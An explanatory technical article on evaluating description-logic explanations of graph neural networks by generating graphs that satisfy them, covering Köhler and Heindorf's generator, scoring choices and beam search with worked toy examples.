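# Scoring explanations of graph neural networks by generating graphs that satisfy them

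## Graph neural networks and logical descriptions of nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as input. It repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours to compute an output for a node or for the whole graph. Engineers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products, forecast traffic and detect fraud. A trained GNN returns a label such as "fraudulent" without explaining why, and several lines of research try to explain such outputs afterwards.

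A candidate explanation is a condition proposed as the reason the model assigns a given label. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) introduced a test for candidate explanations written in a formal logic. The test generates many graphs in which the condition holds and runs the model on each, without examining the model's internals. The higher the model's output for the label, the better the condition scores. The model may behave differently on generated graphs than on real data, and its behavior on either may differ from its behavior on all possible graphs.

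### A computation on four accounts

Köhler and Heindorf work with heterogeneous graphs, in which every node and every edge has exactly one type. In a financial network, the node types might be asset account (A), business account (B), personal account (P) and known criminal account (C), with a single edge type t for a transfer of money. An example graph has four accounts, one of each type, named a, b, p and c. Account a pays b and p, which both pay c. Here, an account's neighbours are the accounts it pays.

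Each layer of a GNN does the same thing at every node. It aggregates the current features of the neighbours into one vector, then combines that vector with the node's own features. In the common form that Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, call "simple", the update is

new x(v) = f( W₁ · x(v) + W₂ · AGG{ x(u) : u is a neighbour of v } + w₀ )

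where training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and w₀, and f is a fixed non-linear function. A usual choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Where a graph has several edge types, the model computes a separate aggregate for each type, multiplies each by its own weights and adds the results.

Real models start from a vector that records each node's type. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses one number per node, 1 for a criminal account and 0 for any other. Suppose the first layer adds a node's own number to the aggregate of its neighbours' numbers, and the second layer computes −1 times the node's own number, plus 2 times the aggregate, minus 3. An account with no neighbours has an aggregate of 0.

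| Account | Pays | Start | After layer 1 | Output with sum | Output with mean or max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, p | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2·2 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 2·1 − 3 = −1 |
| b | c | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 2·1 − 3 = −2 | −2 |
| p | c | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 2·1 − 3 = −2 | −2 |
| c | nobody | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 − 3 = −4 | −4 |

The first layer raises b and p to 1 but leaves a at 0, because neither b nor p is criminal. The second layer then passes the 1 from b and p to a. Two layers therefore carry information across at most two edges.

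The outcome for a depends on the choice of aggregation. Its two neighbours both have the value 1 after the first layer, so their sum is 2, while their mean and maximum are both 1. If a also paid a second business account that pays nobody, that account would have the value 0 after the first layer. The sum would stay at 2 and the maximum at 1, but the mean would drop to 2/3, which would lower the output to about −1.67. Roughly, a sum counts the neighbours that have some property, a mean gives the share of neighbours that have it, and a maximum shows only whether any of them has it.

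The outputs in the table are logits, the unbounded values a model computes for each label before they are converted into probabilities. For a single yes-or-no label, a logit z is usually converted with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a logit of 1 into a probability of 0.73 and a logit of −1 into 0.27. A model that assigns one of several labels computes a logit for each and applies a softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The node classifiers in *ATEX-CF* (2026) do this. Under the sigmoid, logits of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.999994, so a large difference between high logits can be a very small difference in probability.

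### Explaining one prediction and explaining a label

A local explanation gives the reason for a single prediction, such as why the model labelled account a in this graph as fraudulent. GNNExplainer, the first method of this kind for GNNs, looks for a small subgraph around the node that carries as much information as possible about the prediction. For account a, a good explanation would be the four transfers to b, p and c. It would not show whether the model also flags an account that pays two business accounts, or one that pays only a single intermediary.

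Global explanations describe the conditions under which the model assigns a given label to any node. Most global methods produce a graph as the explanation. XGNN uses reinforcement learning to build one step by step, aiming for a high model output for the label. DiGNNExplainer, from *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025), samples synthetic graphs from a generator fitted to the training data and returns, for each class, the one with the highest predicted probability.

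A single graph is a poor way to express a rule that allows alternatives, as Köhler and Heindorf illustrate with an example about fraud. Suppose an asset account is fraudulent if and only if it sends money to at least two different accounts, each business or personal, that each send money to a criminal account. A graph in which the asset account pays one business account and one personal account, and both pay the same criminal account, shows one way to meet this condition. It doesn't show that two business accounts would also meet it, that adding a third intermediary would make no difference, or that the intermediaries could pay different criminal accounts.

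### Class expressions

Köhler and Heindorf replace the graph with a class expression, a formula of description logic that is true of some nodes and false of others. Description logics are formal languages for defining classes of things by their properties and their relations to other things. The standard web ontology language, OWL, is based on them. The small description logic EL combines type names with two operations, "and" (⊓) and "has a neighbour such that" (∃). The richer ALCQ adds "or", "not", "all neighbours" and counting. De Giacomo and Lenzerini describe ALCQ in full in *A Uniform Framework for Concept Definitions in Description Logics*.

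| Logic | Expression | True of a node when |
|---|---|---|
| EL | A | the node has type A |
| EL | ⊤ | always |
| EL | D ⊓ E | D and E are both true of it |
| EL | ∃r.D | D is true of at least one neighbour along an r-edge |
| ALCQ only | ¬D | D is false of it |
| ALCQ only | D ⊔ E | D or E or both are true of it |
| ALCQ only | ∀r.D | D is true of every neighbour along an r-edge |
| ALCQ only | ≥n r.D | D is true of at least n different neighbours along r-edges |
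| ALCQ only | ≤n r.D | D is true of at most n such neighbours |

Each expression D stands for a set of nodes, written Dᴵ, and each edge type r stands for a set of ordered pairs of nodes, written rᴵ. Then (D ⊓ E)ᴵ is the intersection of Dᴵ and Eᴵ, and (∃r.D)ᴵ is the set of all x such that, for some y in Dᴵ, the pair (x, y) is in rᴵ. The additional operations overlap, since ∀r.D means the same as ¬∃r.¬D, and ∃r.D means the same as ≥1 r.D. A node without any r-neighbours satisfies ∀r.D whatever D is. For example, account c, which pays nobody, satisfies "all the accounts it pays are business accounts".

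*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) points out that adding nodes and edges to a graph can never make a true EL expression false, because EL only requires that something be present. ALCQ also allows ∀-expressions, which a single new transfer can falsify.

People can understand such formulas when they are translated into plain English. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025) used class expressions to describe which questions a question-answering system gets right, then turned them into sentences such as "The system can answer questions that have places as answers". In their study with 41 participants, the majority correctly predicted the system's behaviour from the explanation in 80% of cases. The systems were not GNNs, so the result supports the format but not any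 particular explanation of a graph model.

### When a node satisfies an expression

In EL the closest approach to the fraud rule is

A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) ⊓ ∃t.(P ⊓ ∃t.C)

or, in words, an asset account that pays a business account which pays a criminal account, and that also pays a personal account which pays a criminal account. To check whether this is true of a node, draw the expression as a tree. Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies*, use the same representation. The root of the tree has type A. From it one t-edge leads to a node of type B and another to a node of type P, and from each of these a t-edge leads to a node of type C. The tree has five nodes. A node v of the graph satisfies the expression if there is a homomorphism from the tree to the graph that sends the root to v: an assignment of a graph node to every tree node that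 preserves all types and all edges.

Such an assignment exists for the four accounts. It maps the root to a, the B-node to b, the P-node to p, and both C-nodes to c. A homomorphism may map two tree nodes to the same graph node, so one EL expression covers both a shared criminal account and two separate ones.

The same freedom prevents EL from counting. Writing ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) twice does not require two business accounts, since one account can satisfy both copies. The expression above requires two different intermediaries only because no account is both type B and type P. It misses an asset account that pays two business accounts with criminal contacts, which is fraudulent under the rule. The shorter A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) matches that account, but it also matches one with a single such intermediary, which is innocent under the rule. A list of several EL expressions would not solve this, because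 no EL expression can distinguish two business intermediaries from one.

ALCQ states the rule exactly:

A ⊓ ≥2 t.((B ⊔ P) ⊓ ∃t.C)

The "or" covers both kinds of intermediary, and the number restriction requires two different accounts. A single homomorphism from a tree is no longer enough to decide whether a node satisfies such an expression, because counting requires distinct nodes and negation requires something to be absent. Instead, one evaluates the expression from the inside out, using the definitions in the table. Köhler and Heindorf built their method for EL alone and left ALCQ to future work, so their explainer could not have returned the correct answer to their opening example.

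Either kind of expression specifies only part of a graph. Infinitely many graphs contain a node that satisfies the EL expression above, and the test needs a generator, a procedure that produces such graphs at random from the expression. In each graph, the root node satisfies the expression, and the test uses the output for that node.

### Which conditions a GNN can capture

ALCQ is a natural language for explaining GNNs because of a theorem of Barceló and colleagues. They proved that, among the node properties that first-order logic can define, GNNs whose layers combine each node only with its neighbours can capture exactly those that ALCQ can express. The theorem concerns undirected graphs with one edge type and one colour per node from a finite list. A GNN captures a property if it agrees with the formula defining that property on every node of every such graph.

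The last condition is severe, as the toy network shows. With sum aggregation, the network labels all four accounts correctly. But suppose an asset account pays a single business account, which in turn pays three criminal accounts. After the first layer, the business account has the value 3, so the asset account's logit is 2·3 − 3 = 3 and the network wrongly labels it fraudulent. Barceló and colleagues avoid such errors in their proof by using a truncated ReLU, which also reduces values above 1 to 1. With this change, the business account's value is 1 and the asset account's logit is −1. Each component of a node's vector can then hold the truth value of one part of the formula, and successive layers evaluate the formula from its innermost part outwards.

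A GNN whose nodes receive information only from their neighbours cannot capture "this node is red and the graph contains a green node", because L layers carry information at most L steps. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, recolouring the last node green makes the property true of the first node, but the change is too far away to affect the first node's output. GNNs with a global readout, a step that gives every node a summary of the whole graph, do not have this limit. Their exact power was still an open question in 2020. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (Luo and Virtema, 2026) reports that they can express some first-order properties that two-variable first-order logic with counting cannot.

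ALCQ can be more expressive than a particular trained model. It is the upper limit for every aggregation function, but the proof that GNNs reach this limit uses sums. Under mean or maximum aggregation, an account that pays two identical intermediaries receives the same aggregate as an account that pays one, so no choice of weights can capture "at least two". Schönherr and Lutz (2025) proved in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* that, under natural assumptions, mean GNNs cannot even express every combination of "some neighbour" and "all neighbours". They list GraphSAGE, the architecture that Köhler and Heindorf trained, among the influential systems that use the mean.

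ALCQ can also be too inexpressive, because GNNs can compute properties that first-order logic cannot express. Morris and Horrocks give a mean GNN that labels a node exactly when at least half of its neighbours have a certain property. Sum GNNs can test whether a node has more neighbours of one kind than of another, according to *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026). No ALCQ class expression matches either GNN on every graph.

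## Building graphs that satisfy an explanation

An EL expression lists things that must be present around a node, so a program can satisfy it by building them one after another. Köhler and Heindorf's generator recursively splits the expression into parts, builds a piece of graph for each part and joins the pieces. It makes some choices at random, so one expression can produce several different graphs. Köhler and Heindorf generated 100 graphs for each expression in their experiments.

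### The recursive procedure

The procedure takes an expression and the graph built so far, which is empty at the start. It returns the enlarged graph and one node that stands for the expression. Its next step depends on the form of the expression:

- **A named class, such as A.** The procedure adds a new node of type A and returns it.
- **An intersection, such as A ⊓ ∃r.B ⊓ ∃r.C.** It adds a new node of type A. It then runs itself on each remaining part in turn and merges the node it gets back with the A-node.
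- **An existential restriction, ∃r.D.** It flips a fair coin. On heads, it searches the graph built so far for a node of which D is already true, and uses that node if it finds one. On tails, or if the search fails, it runs itself on D to build a new node. Either way, it then adds a node without a type, draws an r-edge from this node to the D-node, and returns the untyped node.

The untyped node is a placeholder that gets its type when the intersection step merges it with the node that step has just created. This works because every intersection in the study contains exactly one named class. The search that produces the expressions starts from the class to be explained and only adds parts of the form ∃r.X, so it never produces A ⊓ B. No node could satisfy that expression in a graph where each node has one type.

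The root node of the finished graph always satisfies the expression. When the procedure reuses a node, D is already true of it, and later steps only add to the graph, which cannot make an EL expression false.

For the fraud expression A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) ⊓ ∃t.(P ⊓ ∃t.C), only the last coin flip affects the graph, because no earlier search can find a node of the right type. On heads, the personal account pays the existing criminal account, which gives the graph of four accounts a, b, p and c. On tails, which is equally likely, the procedure creates a second criminal account. No run produces an asset account with three intermediaries, although such an account also satisfies the expression.

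### A chain or a triangle

Köhler and Heindorf illustrate the coin with the expression A ⊓ ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.A)). The procedure first creates the root, a₁, and then reaches three nested existential restrictions.

| Restriction | Nodes so far | Result of a search |
|---|---|---|
| ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.A)) | a₁ | fails, because a₁ is not of type B; the procedure creates b₁ |
| ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.A) | a₁, b₁ | fails, because b₁ has no neighbours yet; the procedure creates b₂ |
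| ∃r.A | a₁, b₁, b₂ | finds a₁ |

The first two coins therefore have no effect. If the third comes up tails, the procedure creates a second A-node, a₂. It draws the edges only as the recursion returns, from the innermost restriction outwards: b₂ to a₁ or a₂, then b₁ to b₂, then a₁ to b₁. Tails gives the chain a₁ → b₁ → b₂ → a₂, and heads gives the triangle a₁ → b₁ → b₂ → a₁. Each has a probability of 1/2, so a batch of 100 graphs contains about 50 triangles, with a standard deviation of 5.

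Whether the coin affects the output at the root depends on the model. Suppose a node receives information only from the nodes its edges point to. In both graphs, following the edges from the root leads through types A, B, B and A before the chain ends, so a model with fewer than four layers computes the same output for both. If information travels along edges in both directions, a model that sums over neighbours can distinguish the graphs after one layer, since the root has one neighbour in the chain and two in the triangle. A model that takes the mean or maximum cannot distinguish them with any number of layers, because in both graphs every A-node has only B-neighbours and every B-node has one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour.

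Reusing nodes can also produce less natural graphs, because the published pseudocode does not prevent the procedure from joining a node to itself. For A ⊓ ∃r.A, the root is already an A-node when the search for one begins, so half the graphs are a single node with an edge to itself. In a payment network, this would be an account that pays itself.

### What an expression leaves open

An EL expression sets minimum requirements for a graph. *The Distributive, Graded Lattice of EL Concept Descriptions and its Neighborhood Relation* (Kriegel, 2018) makes this precise using results from Lutz and Wolter. Every EL expression has a canonical model, a graph with a root node for the whole expression and one node for each different expression that follows an ∃ inside it. Another EL expression is true of the root exactly when it follows logically from the original expression. For the example above, the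 canonical model is the chain. The triangle has fewer nodes, but its root satisfies more expressions because one can follow r-edges from it forever, while the original expression guarantees only three steps.

The generator determines everything in the graph beyond the minimum that the expression requires. The expression B ⊓ ∃r.A is true of any B-node with an A-node as a neighbour, whatever else the two nodes are connected to and however large the graph is. Köhler and Heindorf's procedure adds only what the expression mentions. The graph has at most as many nodes as the expression has class names, so B ⊓ ∃r.A always produces two nodes and one edge. A B-node with only one neighbour would be unusual in the data they used. Most of that graph was built by attaching each new node with three edges, and the B-nodes in the patterns they planted in it have at least three neighbours each.

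The missing surroundings can change the model's prediction. The expression A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) is true of account a in the network of four accounts, where the toy model with sum aggregation gives a logit of 1. The generator produces only an asset account, a business account and a criminal account in a row. The asset account has a single intermediary with the value 1, so its logit is 2·1 − 3 = −1. The expression is true of the root in both graphs, but the model classifies only account a as fraudulent. One could instead insert the pattern into a real graph, which would supply surroundings from the data.

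Köhler and Heindorf suggest limiting the number of neighbours per node, to make the graphs less dense or closer to the training data, and limiting distance, to prevent long chains. These limits would restrict what the procedure can build, but they would not add the missing surroundings.

An expression about types also doesn't specify node features, such as an account's balance or a paper's keywords, but a model trained on those features needs them as input. Köhler and Heindorf avoided the problem by giving every node the same single feature, set to 1. They propose adding features to the expressions with techniques borrowed from decision trees. An expression could then require a balance above some threshold, but the generator would still have to choose an exact balance and fill in every other feature.

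In later work, *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf learn these choices from data. They train a separate model of graph structure for each graph size, typically between 10 and 15 nodes, and separate models for the features. For a network of authors, papers, terms and conferences, they need one feature model for each of the four classes of author, one for papers and one for terms. Their generator does not take a class expression as input, so it cannot produce graphs that satisfy a given explanation on demand.

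### Equivalent expressions, different graphs

Two expressions are logically equivalent if they are true of the same nodes in every graph. B ⊓ ∃r.A and B ⊓ ∃r.A ⊓ ∃r.A are equivalent because a single A-neighbour satisfies both copies of ∃r.A, but the procedure can build different graphs from them. From B ⊓ ∃r.A, it always builds a B-node with one A-neighbour. For the second copy in the longer expression, it flips a coin, reusing the existing A-node on heads and creating another on tails, so half the graphs have two A-neighbours. With k copies, the number of A-neighbours is 1 plus the number of tails in k − 1 flips, or (k + 1)/2 on average.

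Even when the coin lands heads, the graph may differ from the one built from the shorter expression. The procedure draws a second r-edge to the A-node, and Köhler and Heindorf's definition of a graph allows several edges between two nodes. A model that sums over edges would then count the A-node twice.

Parts can be redundant without being exact copies, and their order matters. The three expressions below are equivalent because an account that pays a business account with a criminal contact also pays a business account. The last column gives the average logit from the toy model with mean aggregation.

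| Expression | Graphs with two business accounts | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) | none | −1 |
| A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) ⊓ ∃t.B | half | −1.5 |
| A ⊓ ∃t.B ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) | all | −2 |

The extra business account pays nobody, so it lowers the mean from 1 to 1/2 and the logit to 2·½ − 3 = −2. If ∃t.B comes last, the procedure can reuse the business account it has already built, but if ∃t.B comes first, the new account has no criminal contact, so the next search rejects it and the procedure has to build another. Swapping two parts of an "and" therefore lowers the average from −1.5 to −2.

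So the score of an explanation depends partly on how someone wrote it. The size of the effect varies with the model. A model with maximum aggregation ignores exact copies of a neighbour, but it can still respond to a neighbour of a new kind. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that GNNs that disregard how often a value occurs among the neighbours correspond to ALC, which is ALCQ without counting. ALC can express "pays a business account that has no criminal contact", which is false in every graph from the first row of the table and true in every graph from the last.

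Redundancy was common in practice. The expression with the highest model output in Köhler and Heindorf's experiment contains twelve class names. Its longest part requires the root, a B-node, to have a D-neighbour with a C-neighbour that has an A-neighbour and a B-neighbour. Seven short parts follow: ∃to.C appears once, and ∃to.A, ∃to.B and ∃to.D appear twice each.

Four of the seven short parts add nothing to the formula's meaning. One ∃to.A and one ∃to.B are repeats, and both copies of ∃to.D follow from the longer part that begins with D. These four parts still affect the graphs, because each can give the root another neighbour. A reader who takes the formula literally would conclude that one neighbour of each type is enough, but the model's output came from graphs that often had more.

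Deleting the redundant parts before building any graphs would remove most of the problem. Baader and Morawska (2010) give three rules for this in *Unification in the Description Logic EL*: drop ⊤ from an intersection, drop duplicate class names, and drop ∃r.D if it is intersected with ∃r.C and every C is a D. Applying the rules until none applies gives a reduced form. Two EL expressions are equivalent exactly when their reduced forms are identical apart from the order and bracketing of their parts. Checking whether every C is a D takes only polynomial time in EL.

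The generator would also need a fixed order for the parts, because the order affects which graphs it creates. For A ⊓ ∃r.B ⊓ ∃r.(C ⊓ ∃r.(B ⊓ ∃r.D)), which has no redundant parts, the procedure always creates two B-nodes. If ∃r.B comes last instead, half the graphs have only one.

However, reduction removes repeated parts, and repeating a part is the only way an EL expression can make this generator give the root several neighbours of the same kind. After reduction, B ⊓ ∃r.A ⊓ ∃r.A always produces one A-neighbour, so the test would miss a model that responds only to two. An expression can require two neighbours explicitly only in a logic that can count.

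### "Or", "not" and counting

ALCQ would let an explanation state such conditions, but it makes graphs harder to build. With "or", the generator must choose which alternative to satisfy. If it builds two intermediaries for the exact fraud rule, A ⊓ ≥2 t.((B ⊔ P) ⊓ ∃t.C), and flips a fair coin for the type of each, a quarter of the graphs have two business accounts, a quarter have two personal accounts and half have one of each. Other probabilities would give a different mixture, and possibly a different score, for the same rule.

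When an explanation includes a count, the generator cannot reuse nodes freely. To satisfy "at least two", it must not use the same node twice, and to satisfy "at most two", it must not add a third suitable neighbour at any later step.

Negation removes the guarantee that the finished graph satisfies the expression. Take an asset account that pays a personal account, and that also pays a business account which pays some asset account that pays no personal account:

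A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.(A ⊓ ¬∃t.P)) ⊓ ∃t.P

A generator for ALCQ has to keep track of what it must not add, or check each finished graph and discard those that don't satisfy the expression. Just extending the search step to handle "not" would not be enough. When the procedure looked for an asset account that pays no personal account, the root would qualify because it has no edges yet. If the coin landed heads, the business account would therefore pay the root. The procedure would then reach ∃t.P and give the root a personal account to pay, making the earlier condition false. Half the graphs would fail to satisfy the expression for this reason.

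Some ALCQ expressions are unsatisfiable. For example, if each node has one type, no graph satisfies A ⊓ ∃t.B ⊓ ∀t.P, because an account cannot pay a business account while paying only personal accounts. "All neighbours" conditions are also a poor fit for a minimal generator, which can satisfy A ⊓ ∀t.B by building an asset account that pays nobody. The model's output for that graph would give no information about payments to business accounts.

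Köhler and Heindorf worried that the two alternatives in a union (a logical "or") might duplicate information. They plan to let edges lead only to newly created nodes, which amounts to removing the coin. They argue that this prevents ambiguity and matches the computation graph of a GNN, the tree of messages that flow into a node over successive layers.

This change would make every EL graph a tree. The chain-and-triangle example would always give the chain, and the order of the parts would no longer matter. Repeated parts would matter more, since B ⊓ ∃r.A ⊓ ∃r.A would produce two A-neighbours every time. Combined with reduction, the change would give equivalent EL expressions the same graph and so the same score. But each expression would have only one graph, so generating 100 would be pointless. The test would also never include two intermediaries that pay the same criminal account, or any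 other closed loop of distinct nodes.

A uniform sampler could generate varied graphs without depending on how the explanation is worded. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *On Exact Sampling in the Two-Variable Fragment of First-Order Logic*, describe an algorithm that draws uniformly from all structures with n elements in which a given sentence is true. Equivalent sentences are true in the same structures, so they give the same distribution. The algorithm handles sentences with two variables and certain counting conditions, and *Lifted Algorithms for Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Sampling* (2023) extends it to C², two-variable logic with "at least k", "at most k" and "exactly k". ALCQ falls within C² because its class expressions correspond to graded modal logic, which Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, describe as a guarded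 fragment of C². One could therefore write a C² sentence that marks exactly one node as the root and requires the class expression to be true of it.

For logics without counting, *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) instead compiles a set of logical rules into a circuit and samples synthetic knowledge graphs from it. The rules may use "or", "not" and "all neighbours", and may follow edges backwards.

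Uniform sampling would still leave important choices to the user, who has to set n. The running time is polynomial in n only for a fixed sentence, so long explanations could still take a long time. The graphs would also be very dense, because any edge that the sentence does not constrain is present with a probability of 1/2. In a graph of 21 nodes, the root would have about ten neighbours whatever the explanation was. Wang and colleagues also allow weights, which can make edges rarer. If a present edge has weight w and an absent one has weight 1, the probability of an unconstrained edge is w/(1 + w). A weight of 1/9 reduces it to 10%, but the logic gives no reason to prefer one weight to another.

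## Turning the model's outputs into a score

Once the generator has built m graphs for a class expression, the test runs the model on each graph and reads the logit for the label at the root node. It then combines the m logits into one number, the expression's response score. Köhler and Heindorf also subtract a penalty for length:

score(D) = aggr{ f(g₁), …, f(gₘ) } − λ · length(D)

Here f(g) is the logit at the root of graph g, and aggr is a function such as the mean or the maximum. The length of D is the number of class names in it, counting repeats, and λ is the penalty for each class name.

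If aggr is the mean, the first term estimates the expected logit of a graph that the generator produces for D. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) uses the same kind of estimate. It explains a label by learning a probability distribution over graphs, and it approximates the expected output under that distribution by the mean over K sampled graphs. Training adjusts this distribution to raise the output, whereas in Köhler and Heindorf's test the expression and the coin flips fix the distribution.

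The estimate becomes more precise as m grows. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2 across graphs, the standard error of their mean is 2/√100 = 0.2 for 100 graphs and 0.02 for 10,000.

However, generating more graphs only brings the estimate closer to the generator's average, which can be far from the average on real data. For A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C), the toy model with sum aggregation gives a logit of −1 on the only graph the generator can build, but 1 for account a. If nine in ten real accounts that satisfy the expression get a logit of 1, like account a, and the rest get −1, their average logit is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8, while the mean over generated graphs is −1 for any m.

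### Mean, maximum or share

Köhler and Heindorf describe averaging the model's outputs in their introduction, allow either the mean or the maximum in their method, and list maxima in their results. They do not state which one guided their search. Another possible score is the share of graphs with a positive logit. For a single yes-or-no label, this is the share of graphs to which the model assigns the label.

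The way outputs are turned into a score can determine which explanation scores highest. The table compares three expressions, each with five graphs. The scores in the last column are calculated after converting each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function.

| Expression | Logits | Mean | Maximum | Share positive | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 4, 4, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
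| D₂ | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| D₃ | 9, 9, −1, −1, −1 | 3 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

The maximum is higher for D₁ than for D₂, while the mean and the share are higher for D₂. D₃ differs from D₁ only in its two highest logits, which raise its mean above that of D₂ even though the model still rejects three of its five graphs. A few very high logits can therefore produce a high mean when the model rejects most of the graphs. The share avoids this problem, but it ignores how far each logit is from zero, so it gives the same score to all expressions whose graphs all get the label.

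The maximum also depends on the batch size m. A graph that the generator produces 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 100. If that graph has the highest logit, two such batches for the same expression will have different maxima 46% of the time. Maxima are comparable only between batches of the same size, and even then they tend to be higher for expressions whose graphs depend on more of the generator's coin flips. An expression with many restrictions can produce many different graphs, which gives it more chances of an extreme output even if the average stays the same.

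### Logits or probabilities

With one yes-or-no label, a higher logit always means a higher probability, so replacing logits with probabilities doesn't change the ranking of expressions by maximum. The share also stays the same if the cut-off moves from a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5. The ranking by mean can change, because the sigmoid compresses high logits. In the table, D₃ has a higher mean logit than D₂ (3 versus 1.5) but a lower mean probability (0.56 versus 0.82).

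When the model chooses among several labels, its choice depends on how their logits compare. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the softmax function gives the highest probability to the label with the highest logit. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding the same value to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model computes logits for "fraudulent" and "legitimate". On one graph they are 12 and 13, so the probability of "fraudulent" is 0.27. On another they are 1 and −1, so the probability is 0.88. A search for a high "fraudulent" logit would pick the first graph, even though the model labels it legitimate.

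Köhler and Heindorf use nodes with the labels 0 and 1, and report only the model's output for label 1. If the model has a separate logit for label 0, a high output for label 1 doesn't by itself show that the model assigned label 1. The share would have to count the graphs on which the label's logit exceeds all the others.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) also give a reason to use logits, the raw class scores before the softmax. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they generated images that maximise an image classifier's logit for a class such as "goose". The softmax probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, so an image optimised for probability might show the absence of other classes instead of the presence of the chosen one. When they tried maximising probabilities, the images were less clear. Wang and Shen also use logits, but Das and Heindorf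 use the maximum probability to select graphs in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*.

One could report both the logit, to show how strongly the graphs drive the label's output, and the share of graphs for which the model predicts the label, to show whether that output is high enough to determine the prediction.

### The length penalty

A search that only adds parts to an expression needs a penalty on length to make it stop. Köhler and Heindorf set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.5, so adding a class name improves the score only if it raises the combined logit by more than 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues use a penalty of the same form, subtracting λ times the sum of the image's squared pixel values from the class score.

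The right value of λ depends on the scale of the outputs. If probabilities replaced logits, a λ of 0.5 would be far too large, because the combined probability can rise by at most 1, which would offset the penalty for only two more class names.

Köhler and Heindorf's formula subtracts the penalty, but their pseudocode adds it. With the plus sign, each class name would add half a point to the score, so the search would favor long expressions even if the extra parts did nothing. The sign affects which expression ranks first. The table applies both versions to the three expressions they list as having the highest outputs, assuming the search used the maximum.

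| Expression | Maximum logit | Class names | Penalty subtracted | Penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.52 | 12 | 6.52 | 18.52 |
| Second | 12.39 | 11 | 6.89 | 17.89 |
| Third | 11.89 | 12 | 5.89 | 17.89 |

Under the formula, the second expression should have had the best score. Köhler and Heindorf sort the three expressions by output before any penalty, so the published order does not show which sign their program used. They surely intended the minus sign, since they describe the penalty as subtracting the number of classes.

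The sign also determines whether the four redundant parts of the first expression add 2 points to its score or subtract 2. With a minus sign, the shorter equivalent would score higher unless the extra neighbours raised the output by more than 2 points.

### The beam search

To find high-scoring expressions, Köhler and Heindorf use beam search, which keeps a fixed number k of candidates, extends each one and retains the best k of the old and new candidates together. It works as follows:

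1. Create k starting expressions of the form B ⊓ ∃r.X, where B is the node type to explain and X is a random node type.
2. Copy each candidate and mutate the copy by adding one restriction ∃r.Y, where Y is also random. With equal probability, attach it to a random intersection or to a random class name in the expression.
3. Generate m graphs for each mutated expression and compute its score.
4. Sort the 2k candidates by score and keep the best k.
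5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n iterations.

For example, a mutation can turn B ⊓ ∃to.A into B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.C, which adds a second neighbour, or into B ⊓ ∃to.(A ⊓ ∃to.C), which adds a condition on the first. Mutations never delete or replace a part, so if an early addition turns out to be useless, the search can avoid it only by returning to a candidate that lacks it.

The published settings are k = 10,000, n = 10, m = 100 and λ = 0.5. Köhler and Heindorf chose them by trial and report that small changes made no significant difference. Scoring 10,000 mutated expressions in each of ten iterations produces 100,000 scores and requires 10 million runs of the model. Building the graphs takes most of the running time, and it takes longer for longer expressions.

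The number of iterations also limits the length of the explanation. A starting expression has two class names and each iteration adds at most one, so no expression can have more than 12. The three expressions with the highest outputs have 12, 11 and 12 class names. They may therefore have stopped growing because the search ran out of iterations, not because the penalty outweighed the benefit of another part.

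Despite its width of 10,000, the search starts with little variety. The data have four node types, so there are only four possible starting expressions, each with about 2,500 copies. The first round of mutation can produce at most 32 different expressions, 16 by adding a neighbour to the root and 16 by extending the existing neighbour. The pseudocode does not remove duplicates, so an average expression then has roughly 300 copies, each scored separately on its own 100 graphs. The copies whose graphs happen to score well rank highest.

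### Why the winner's score is too high

Luck also affects comparisons between expressions. A mean over 100 random graphs can be above or below the expression's true average. The expression with the highest score tends to be one whose graphs happened to score high, so its score is too high on average. The score of an expression picked in advance would not have this bias.

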